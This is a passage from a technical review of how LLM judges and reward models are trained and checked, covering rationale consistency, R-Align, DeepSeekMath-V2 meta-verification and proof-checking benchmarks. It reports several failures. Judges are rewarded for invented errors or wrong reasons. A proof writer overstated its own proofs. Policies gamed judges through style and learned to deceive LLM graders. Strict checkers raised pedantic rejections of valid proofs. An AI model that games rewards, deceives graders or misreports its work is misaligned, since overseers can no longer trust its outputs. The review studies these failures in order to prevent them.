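They used these scores to choose training examples, including about 3,000 pairs of judgements in which both reached the correct verdict but one gave better reasons. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained on these examples scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench. A judge trained on examples chosen from the same data by verdict alone scored 73.5% and 48.3%. This suggests that considering reasons when choosing training examples can improve verdicts even without a human list to copy, though the training was not reinforcement learning.

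### Worse reasoning or a neglected list

Rationale consistency may have dropped because the judge reasons worse after verdict-only training, or because it reasons as well as before but writes the list of reasons less carefully, since the list doesn't affect the reward. The study measures only the list, and much of the reasoning probably comes before it, since the judge is prompted to think carefully first and its output can run to 12,000 tokens.

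Several results suggest neglect. The share of evidence-based reasons fell by half, but the number of recovered human points on HelpSteer3 fell by only a sixth, so the judge still mentioned most of the human points it had mentioned before. The flaw that grew most, one-sided praise, is partly a matter of wording. The judge whose reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases also had the most accurate verdicts, so a judge can reach accurate verdicts without giving reasons that agree with them.

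The strongest evidence that verdict-only training worsens reasoning is that rewarding the reasons as well improved the verdicts on both benchmarks. If the listed reasons had no effect on the verdict, improving them shouldn't have helped. But this shows only that verdict-only training leaves room for improvement, not that it damages reasoning the judge already had. Showing damage would require the untrained models' verdict accuracy on the same benchmarks, which Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report. The combined reward might also help simply because it carries more information, especially when all eight verdicts are correct.

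Of RM-Bench's four categories, the verdict-only 30B judge did worst in chat, and its counterpart trained on reasons improved on it most there. Style can easily mislead a judge in chat, so we'd expect this pattern if some of the new remarks about format and tone reflected how the judge was really deciding. The remarks themselves are weak evidence, because judges' explanations don't reliably show what influenced their verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judges' explanations often changed to fit, though it covers only summarisation and gives no margins of error.

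The truncation test that Yu and colleagues used on puzzles could help settle the question. A researcher would stop the judge just before its list, force a verdict, and count how often it differed from the usual one. If the verdict rarely changed, either before or after training, the list never had much influence, and its decline would be little evidence about the reasoning. The researcher could then run the matching test on the text before the list. If that text recovered as many human points after verdict-only training as before, neglect would be the better explanation.

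Either explanation is a problem for anyone who uses the list to check a verdict. Yu and colleagues' results suggest the problem is avoidable. In their puzzle experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning made the model's written reasoning more influential and easier to check. Adding a direct reward for those two properties also worked, and the answers stayed as accurate as with the answer-only reward.

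## What happens to models trained on such a judge: the R-Align experiments

A policy model usually receives only the judge's verdicts or scores, so bad reasons can harm it only by leading to bad verdicts on the answers it learns to write. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University looked for this harm by training the same policy model on the verdicts of seven judges. The policy did best with a judge they had rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts, but it's less clear that the reasons made the difference.

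### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues began by comparing RRM-32B, which was trained to judge using a reward for correct verdicts, with Qwen3-14B, a general model that can also act as a judge. The two models' verdicts were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
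|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The team then used each judge to train a policy model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation. With RRM-32B as the judge, the policy's average score on those tests collapsed.

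The last two columns of the table suggest why. Suppose a judge decides 60 of every 100 comparisons by which answer has clearer headings. This can work well on ordinary pairs of answers, because careful writers often use clear headings. But a policy model in training can learn to put clear headings on all its answers. It then wins those 60 comparisons regardless of their content, and only the other 40 still reward good content. A benchmark with fixed answers can't reveal this weakness.

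RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training, so the reasons they give aren't the only possible cause of the collapse. The smaller RRM-7B is extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, and if RRM-32B is similarly sensitive, that could explain part of the collapse.

### Scoring the reasons

Besides label accuracy and spurious correctness (the share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason), Lai and colleagues use a fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a right reason:

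fidelity score = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3 it is 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

A judge's reason counts as right if it matches a reference. In the paper's example, a user says they froze during a presentation. Answer A offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, while answer B explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge chooses A because a list is easy to scan. In the reference, A is better because it is kinder, so the judge's verdict is right but its reason is wrong.

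Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several human reviewers and had to accept their findings as true. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference have labels but no comments, so Gemini saw which answer had won and had to explain why. If it found no important differences, it had to show how minor ones, such as tone or formatting, justified the label. A mistaken label therefore produces a reference that defends the mistake. When Gemini judged the PPE pairs without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels, so it probably had to defend an answer it would have rejected in more than a third of its PPE references.

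Gemini was also the meta-judge that graded the rationales. It picked out the decisive points in the reference, checked whether the judge had named them, and marked the rationale correct or incorrect. Vague remarks, such as "A is more detailed", did not count. People graded 53 of the HelpSteer3 rationales the same way, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90. They used the same references, though, so this agreement is evidence that Gemini compares texts reliably but little evidence that its references are right.

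Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, between 1.6% and 5.6%, though some of that may be agreement with itself. But strong models from other companies also had low rates on HelpSteer3, 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning switched on. Lai and colleagues argue that capable judges tend to give the same reasons, so the references reflect more than one model's preferences.

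The rates still depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 12.4% here, but 26.1% in the RM-NLHF study, which also used HelpSteer3.

### Verdict-only training at two sizes

Lai and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using PPO instead of GRPO. At each size, they trained one judge with the ordinary verdict reward and another with the R-Align reward, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and the meta-judge approves the reason, and 0 otherwise. In the compound interest example, only the two rollouts that cite the wrong formula would receive a reward of 1. Gemini was too expensive to grade every rollout, so a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them during training, using references that Gemini had written.

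| Judge and benchmark | Label accuracy before | Verdicts only | R-Align | Spurious correctness before | Verdicts only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE Preference | 62.2% | 63.7% | 63.6% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
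| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

For the 14B judge, verdict-only training made the verdicts slightly more accurate and the reasons clearly worse on all three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the share of verdicts that were correct and had a right reason (the fidelity score) fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

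At 8B, spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the fidelity score improved from 62.4% to 66.1%, because the judge gave many more correct verdicts and the share with wrong reasons hardly changed.

After verdict-only training, the two sizes of judge had similar rates of spurious correctness, although the 14B judge had given better reasons before training. One interpretation is that rewarding only the verdict does the most damage to reasons that are better than a correct verdict requires, but two judges are too few to establish this.

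The RightDiff experiments fit the same pattern. Chen, Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8B judge to list the differences between two answers and separate the important ones from the superficial ones. This judge gave good reasons at first, with a spurious correctness of only 10.8% on HelpSteer3. Verdict-only training raised that to 22.5%, while label accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%. On RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to which answer is better, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The spurious correctness rates for RightDiff and R-Align aren't directly comparable because different models wrote the references.

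### The policies

To train the policies, Lai and colleagues had another StepFun model write one answer to each prompt. The policy then wrote its own answer, and the judge compared the two. The policy's reward was +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 if not. An answer much longer than the StepFun model's also got −1, which limited how much the policy could gain by writing longer answers.

The R-Align experiments tested each policy on eight benchmarks. Five cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions, and a program can check their answers. The other three test conversation, and language models grade the answers. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the published scores.

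| Judge used for training | All eight | Five checkable | Three conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made almost no difference to the scores of policies trained with it. The average policy score fell by 0.5 points at 8B and rose by 0.3 at 14B. Policies trained with the R-Align judges scored higher than the verdict-only judges' policies, by 2.1 points at 8B and 2.3 at 14B.

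None of the judges improved the policy on the checkable tests, so the gain in the averages came entirely from conversation. Of the judges in the table, the 8B verdict-only one produced the policy with the lowest checkable score. That policy scored 4.5 points higher on conversation than the one trained with the untrained judge, but 3.5 points lower on the checkable tests. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 58.3 and the other policy scored 64.8.

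R-Align beat verdict-only training on both kinds of test. On tests with checkable answers, it led by only 1.7 points at 8B and 1.2 at 14B, but this part of the gain is more trustworthy because the policy's style doesn't affect scores marked against an answer key. Lai and colleagues give no margins of error, so leads this small could be due to chance.

The 8B comparison is the better test of whether a judge's reasons matter, because the two trained 8B judges were within 0.6 points in label accuracy on every benchmark but differed by up to 12.5 points in spurious correctness. At 14B, the R-Align judge also had higher label accuracy on RewardBench 2, which alone could make it better for training other models.

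Even at 8B, the R-Align judge had an advantage besides the different reward. Its training used explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, while the verdict-only judge had only the labels. The policy may have benefited from what Gemini taught the judge about good answers rather than from the judge's sound reasoning. To separate the two effects, a researcher could first fine-tune both judges on Gemini's explanations, then reward one for verdicts alone and the other for verdicts and reasons.

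### The Qwen team's comparison

The Qwen study is a second test, with a different policy. Wang, Liu and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter base model, taught it to follow basic instructions, and trained it for 90 steps with one of their two 30B judges. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model.

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
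|---|---|---|
| Before training on a judge | 41.1% | 12.6% |
| Judge trained on verdicts alone | 62.0% | 19.1% |
| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 69.1% | 21.2% |

On both sets of prompts, the verdict-only judge produced about three quarters of the improvement that the other judge did. The 7.1-point difference in creative writing is well outside the published margins of error, but the margins overlap on hard prompts.

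Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a word limit or an element the story must include. A judge that doesn't check them lets the policy ignore them. That is plausible, but the judge trained on reasons also gave more accurate verdicts on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so this comparison can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better verdicts. The team also didn't train a policy with the untrained judge, so the results don't show whether verdict-only training made the judge better or worse for training policies.

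Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts doesn't always produce much better policies. In the EnGRICH experiments, policies trained with an RM-NLHF judge were about as good as those trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts, although the bonus for reasons had barely changed the judge's accuracy in that case.

### A correlation across seven judges

Lai and colleagues also compared each judge's benchmark scores with the average score of the policy it trained, using the six judges in the policy table and RRM-32B. A correlation of 1 means the two scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The columns without RRM-32B are calculated from the published scores.

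| Benchmark | Label accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Across all seven judges, fidelity appears to predict the policy's score almost perfectly, and label accuracy hardly predicts it at all. Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B, which has ordinary label accuracy but the lowest fidelity, and the policy trained with it does very poorly. Without RRM-32B, fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but label accuracy also predicts the score fairly well.

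Seven judges would be a small sample even if none were unusual. With seven cases, the standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.947 runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. For a correlation of 0.366, it runs from about −0.53 to 0.88, so the two intervals overlap.

The judges aren't independent either, because the two R-Align judges learned to match Gemini's references and Gemini then graded them against more of its own. This may have inflated their fidelity scores, which are the highest of the seven. It can't have inflated their policies' scores in the same way, because the policy benchmarks don't use those references.

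Fidelity also fails to predict how verdict-only training of the judges affected the policies trained with them. At 8B, verdict-only training raised fidelity on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, but the policy got slightly worse. At 14B, it lowered fidelity on all three benchmarks, but the policy got slightly better. The policy changes are small enough to be chance, so they don't refute the idea that fidelity matters, but they do mean that the correlation depends mainly on RRM-32B at one end and the R-Align judges at the other.

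### Later tests

Sun and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, tested the R-Align 8B judge and found it about as accurate as their own 8B judge trained on examples chosen by verdict alone. The R-Align judge scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench. It also changed its verdict on 28% of HelpSteer3 pairs when the answers swapped places, so rewarding its reasons had not removed position bias.

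Other teams have trained good policies with judges that they rewarded for their reasoning. Chen, Huang and colleagues used the RightDiff judge to train a policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach the policy to favour the one the judge preferred. The policy's average win rate on two chat benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 48.7%, while policies trained with the best rival reward models reached 47.1%. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with the verdict-only version of the same judge, so it doesn't show how much the reward for reasons contributed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, who supervised the steps of their judge's evaluation, report the highest average among the reward models they compared.

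Training a policy also requires verdicts that distinguish between its answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared checking one criterion at a time with checking all of them in a single call. The single call lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. It also gave every answer in a group the same reward more often, though ratings out of ten usually made this less common.

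*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) most directly challenges the use of label accuracy to evaluate how well a judge trains other models. The paper compares two kinds of short-story judges. Reasoning judges learned from a verdict reward through GRPO, while answer-only judges learned to output just A or B through supervised fine-tuning. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and also rated the finished policies.

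The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. With 4B judges and a 4B policy, the policy peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge.

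The policy trained with the reasoning judge then got worse and finished at 501. Verdict training had raised this judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but a policy trained with the judge as it was before verdict training finished at 542. Earlier, less accurate versions of a reasoning judge could also produce better policies than the final version.

This resembles the collapse with RRM-32B, but Raychev and colleagues didn't grade the judges' reasons, so unsound reasoning is only one possible cause. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and the larger judge that rated the policies was an answer-only model, which may have biased the comparison towards judges of that kind. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

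*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Training with non-reasoning judges easily led to reward hacking, while training with reasoning judges produced policies that scored well with the stronger judge that had supplied the labels. But those policies scored well by learning to write answers that deceived language-model judges, including on Arena-Hard. The Qwen study's policy comparison relies entirely on a later version of that benchmark, and R-Align's largest gain over the starting policy, from 26.5 to 60.2, was on the same version. Some of the improvement in both studies may therefore also come from answers that fool the grader.

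## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof checker that could invent errors and still be rewarded

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to write and check proofs. The system's judge could report imaginary errors and still earn full reward. The researchers fixed this by using the fact that proofs leave less room for disagreement than chat answers, since a mathematician can look at the step in question and see whether a reported error is there. People can reasonably disagree about why one chat answer is better than another, so researchers usually grade a judge's reasons in that setting by comparing them with a reference.

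### A reward for the score

The judge reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. For training, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The reward is

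R = format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s′ is the judge's score and s is the expert's. The format term is 1 if the output contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

This reward gives half credit for a score that is off by 0.5, unlike a 0-or-1 verdict reward, so hedging can raise the judge's expected reward. Suppose the judge assigns a proof a 45% chance of deserving 1, a 45% chance of deserving 0, and a 10% chance of deserving 0.5. A score of 0.5 earns 0.55 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.50.

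Like a verdict reward, it ignores the listed errors. Suppose the task is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even, and the proof reads: "If n is even, write n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is even. So if n² is even, n is even." This proves only the converse, that an even n has an even square, so the expert gives it 0. The judge writes four rollouts:

| Error the judge reports | Score | Reward | Advantage |
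|---|---|---|---|
| The proof shows only the converse | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| (2k)² is 2k², not 4k² | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| The proof should state that k is a whole number | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | −1.51 |

The second rollout labels correct algebra as wrong, yet training reinforces that rollout as strongly as the first. This can happen only when the proof is flawed, because a judge that invents an error in a valid proof and lowers its score to match loses reward.

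### Grading the reported errors

Shao and colleagues call their solution meta-verification. It has three steps:

1. Mathematicians graded a sample of the judge's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The team trained a second model, a meta-judge, to predict those grades from the problem, the proof and the analysis. Its reward had the same form as the judge's, a format check times closeness to the expert's grade.
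3. They trained the judge again, multiplying its old reward by the meta-judge's grade. They also trained it to grade analyses, so the final model can do both jobs.

An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or the score it gives doesn't fit the errors it found. In the example, the analysis that invented an algebra mistake now gets no reward. The four advantages become +1.51, −0.90, +0.30 and −0.90, so training discourages inventing an error as strongly as failing to find any.

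The meta-judge does not lower its grade for errors that the judge missed. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the score part of the reward penalises a missed error.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the grades came from the meta-judge, and the judge had been trained to get high grades from it, so part of the rise may come from exploiting the meta-judge's mistakes. New grades from mathematicians would have been a better test.

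The average also includes analyses that report no errors, and these nearly always score 1. If they made up half the total, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, so invented errors may have been more common at first than 0.85 suggests.

The meta-judge has the same weakness it corrects in the judge. It writes out its objections to an analysis before grading it, but its reward depends only on the grade, so it could dismiss an analysis for an imaginary reason and still earn full reward.

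### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

Shao and colleagues then used the judge to train a policy model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call its proof correct even if the judge easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

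The judge supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is the closeness of the model's own score to the judge's, multiplied by the meta-judge's grade for the analysis. If every analysis that gets the score right also gets a grade of 1, and so does every analysis that reports no errors, the rewards are:

| Judge's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
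| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for reporting a fatal error in its proof than for leaving it out, but it gets a far higher reward for fixing the error before it finishes. It never gains by writing a bad proof just to report the error, because even a correct proof with a completely inaccurate self-assessment gets a reward of 0.76.

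With a large amount of computation, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge's scores. The proofs of fully solved problems had also passed all 64 of the judge's checks, and a judge that often approved bad proofs could hardly have guided the search so well. But Shao and colleagues don't report results for a proof writer trained with the earlier judge, so it's unclear how much meta-verification contributed.

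### Replacing human labels

As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder for people to spot, and labelling new proofs took longer. The team automated the labelling by having the judge analyse each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported an error, the model checked that analysis several times, and the analysis counted only if most checks confirmed it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were confirmed, that score became the label. If no reported error was confirmed, the label was 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

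Repetition helps because the checker may miss a subtle error in most readings. If it has a 10% chance of finding the error in each reading, it will miss it in all 64 independent readings only about 0.1% of the time. Repetition also multiplies false alarms. If the checker invents an error in 5% of readings, 64 readings of a valid proof will produce about three false alarms, so the automated labels need the second check.

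This method replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure. The main risk is an error that the model can't recognise at all. Readings by the same model aren't independent, so they can all miss the same error, and the flawed proof then enters the training data labelled as perfect.

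Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that voting doesn't always help. They had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. It accepted seven, and a majority vote over five judgements didn't fix this. DeepSeek's rule is more cautious than a majority vote, since a few confirmed reports of an error can outweigh many readings that found none.

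### Right verdicts on harder proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models reject flawed proofs for the right reasons. They collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof in full and separated fatal errors from small, fixable ones.

One of the proofs is meant to show that, among all curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal gap. It also mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. A judge that rejects this proof only because of the signs reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

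A model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each judge's analysis with the experts' notes. Rejecting an invalid proof earns 1 if the analysis covers all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. A wrong verdict earns 0. These are the results for five of the eleven models and settings tested:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, with reasons |
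|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Across all eleven, grading the reasons cut the average score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points, from 57.5% to 45.2%. The partial credit makes this drop hard to interpret. The average correct rejection earned 0.79, which could mean either that nearly all of them identified the fatal error but missed something smaller, or that 43% missed the fatal error and the rest were perfect.

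The last two models in the table accepted over 95% of valid proofs, but scored under a third on invalid ones when their reasons were also graded. Stricter models wrongly rejected valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error.

### Stricter judges and better judges

Kong and colleagues also trained a judge from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, comparing a reward for the verdict alone with one that used the partial-credit grades above. They tested it on 94 held-out proofs:

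| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Same, with more data and eight checks per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Both rewards made the judge stricter, so it rejected more valid proofs. Rewarding the reasons helped it catch more invalid proofs, but the 4.8-point difference amounts to fewer than five proofs on this small test. The larger gains came from adding difficult proofs and repaired versions of flawed ones to the training data, and from accepting a proof only if it passed all eight checks.

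Mahdavi and colleagues asked whether such training teaches a judge mathematics or only makes it stricter. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs, rewarding it for correct verdicts. They tested it on competition proofs and on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had reached the right answer. The last column is calculated from their published figures.

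| Judge | Accepted proofs that were valid | Valid proofs accepted | Right-answer solutions accepted | Wrong-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 67.4% | About 44% |
| Trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 17.2% | About 10% |
| Untrained, with a stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 15.5% | About 8% |

Training looks very successful on proofs. On the numerical problems, however, the judge accepted far fewer solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong, and the share of accepted solutions with the right answer hardly changed (60.4% before training and 62.6% after). Some of the rejected solutions with right answers may have contained bad reasoning, but if the judge had become better at mathematics, wrong answers should have made up a noticeably smaller share of the solutions it accepted.

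Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognise stylistic signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated. An untrained model with a stricter prompt behaved almost the same way (last row of the table), which supports their explanation.

Their dataset also made shortcuts easy to find. One simple rule marks a proof right only if its text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. It matched 65% of the labels in the test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. Language models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens.

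*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with 0-or-1 rewards for long proof analyses. Early in training, the judges tended to accept proofs, and acceptances were much shorter than rejections, which have to locate a flaw. Because GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, it strengthened hasty acceptances most. Giving every token equal weight instead led to long, repetitive outputs, so the team used a mixture of the two methods.

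The other problem was that garbled reasoning earned the reward when it happened to end in the right verdict, so it spread. In the cases the team inspected, the judge often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps. The team added a second model that cancelled the reward for repetitive or malformed text. With both fixes, training raised the accuracy of their 32-billion-parameter judge from 72.5% to 82.4%. The second model doesn't check the mathematics, so the judge can still earn full reward by inventing an error, as long as the text is fluent and the verdict is right.

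### Rewarding the location of an error

Asking the judge where the first error occurs is a way to reward reasons that takes less work. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had experts mark the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. Their judge gets −1 for a wrong verdict. Otherwise it gets λ^d, where d is the number of steps between its answer and the expert's, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, naming step 7 when the error is in step 5 earns 0.25.

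On the team's own test, without reference answers, the judge's verdicts were 83.1% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 71.9% when it also had to name the exact step. This reward makes inventing errors less effective, since most invented errors will be in the wrong step. But the judge can still be rewarded for an imaginary error if it is in the same step as a real one.

Expert labels are expensive, so *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. A model writes each step in both English and Lean. The first step that fails in Lean is labelled wrong, along with every step after it, and the judge learns to label the English steps. Its step labels determine 70% of its reward and its verdict determines 30%. For a flawed proof, the step part is the share of correct steps the judge accepts multiplied by the share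 of wrong steps it rejects, so the judge can't earn much by giving every step the same label.

Before this training, a small, 4-billion-parameter judge labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 test proofs. The training raised that share to 74.7%. Four leading commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. But the test proofs came from the same process as the training data. On olympiad proofs graded by people, the judge improved from 53.8% to 66.4%, while the commercial models scored above 80%.

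The labels may mark errors that don't exist, because a step can fail in Lean even when the mathematics is sound. A judge trained on such labels is rewarded for rejecting sound mathematics. The team removed the types of failure that mostly came from sound steps, but in each of the two largest types that remained, Claude Opus 5 judged that 13 of 30 steps labelled wrong were sound.

### Checking an error and finding one

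Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and that models can learn it from fewer examples. There is good reason to expect this, because a judge may have to examine every step of a proof to find an error, while a meta-judge can go straight to the step the judge named. Saunders and colleagues relied on the same assumption.

Direct evidence is limited. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people answer school mathematics questions, critique pairs of other people's answers, or assess pairs of critiques. Accuracy was 66.3% for answering, 82.5% for critiquing and 90.6% for assessing critiques, with similar time per question. But people who assessed critiques also benefited from the earlier work. With the same total effort, a vote among critiques reached 86.6%, about three questions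 out of 64 below assessing critiques. On an English reading test, the advantage disappeared. The AI models tested mostly failed to improve by assessing critiques.

Results from proof checking are more encouraging. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that when a model judges a proof several times, at least one judgement often identifies the real mistake. They had models pick the best of their own judgements. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were valid from 46% to 54%, but the model also rejected more valid proofs.

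*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that must confirm a flaw before it rejects a proof. In a small test, it caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of 11 valid ones. Simpler checkers missed the flaws and raised pedantic objections to valid proofs.

A meta-judge can verify less in a preference judgement than in a proof check. It can confirm that a chat answer is long, but whether the length is a fault depends on the reader. In the RM-NLHF study, automatic graders were less accurate when they had no human critique to compare with. A single fatal error is also enough to reject a proof, but a real fault in one chat answer doesn't settle which of two is better, because the other may have a worse one.

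Proofs also involve some judgement about how much detail is enough. The strict checker rejected one valid proof because the proof divided by numbers that the stated conditions allowed to be zero. The human expert had accepted the step because specialists take for granted that these numbers are positive.

When the judge reports no errors, checking its verdict is also no easier than finding errors in the first place, because the meta-judge has no particular step to look at and must search the whole proof again. Meta-verification can therefore make a judge's reports of errors more reliable, but it does much less about missed errors, which were the more common failure for most of the models that Kong and colleagues tested.

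## Critique-RL: when a critique must help correct an answer

DeepSeek's method needs a person or a trained meta-judge to decide whether each reported error is real. An easier way to make the reward depend on a critique's content is to give the critique to a model that revises the answer, and reward the critic if the revised answer is right. An answer key or a set of tests can check the revised answer, so the critique doesn't need to be graded.

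### CTRL: feedback on code

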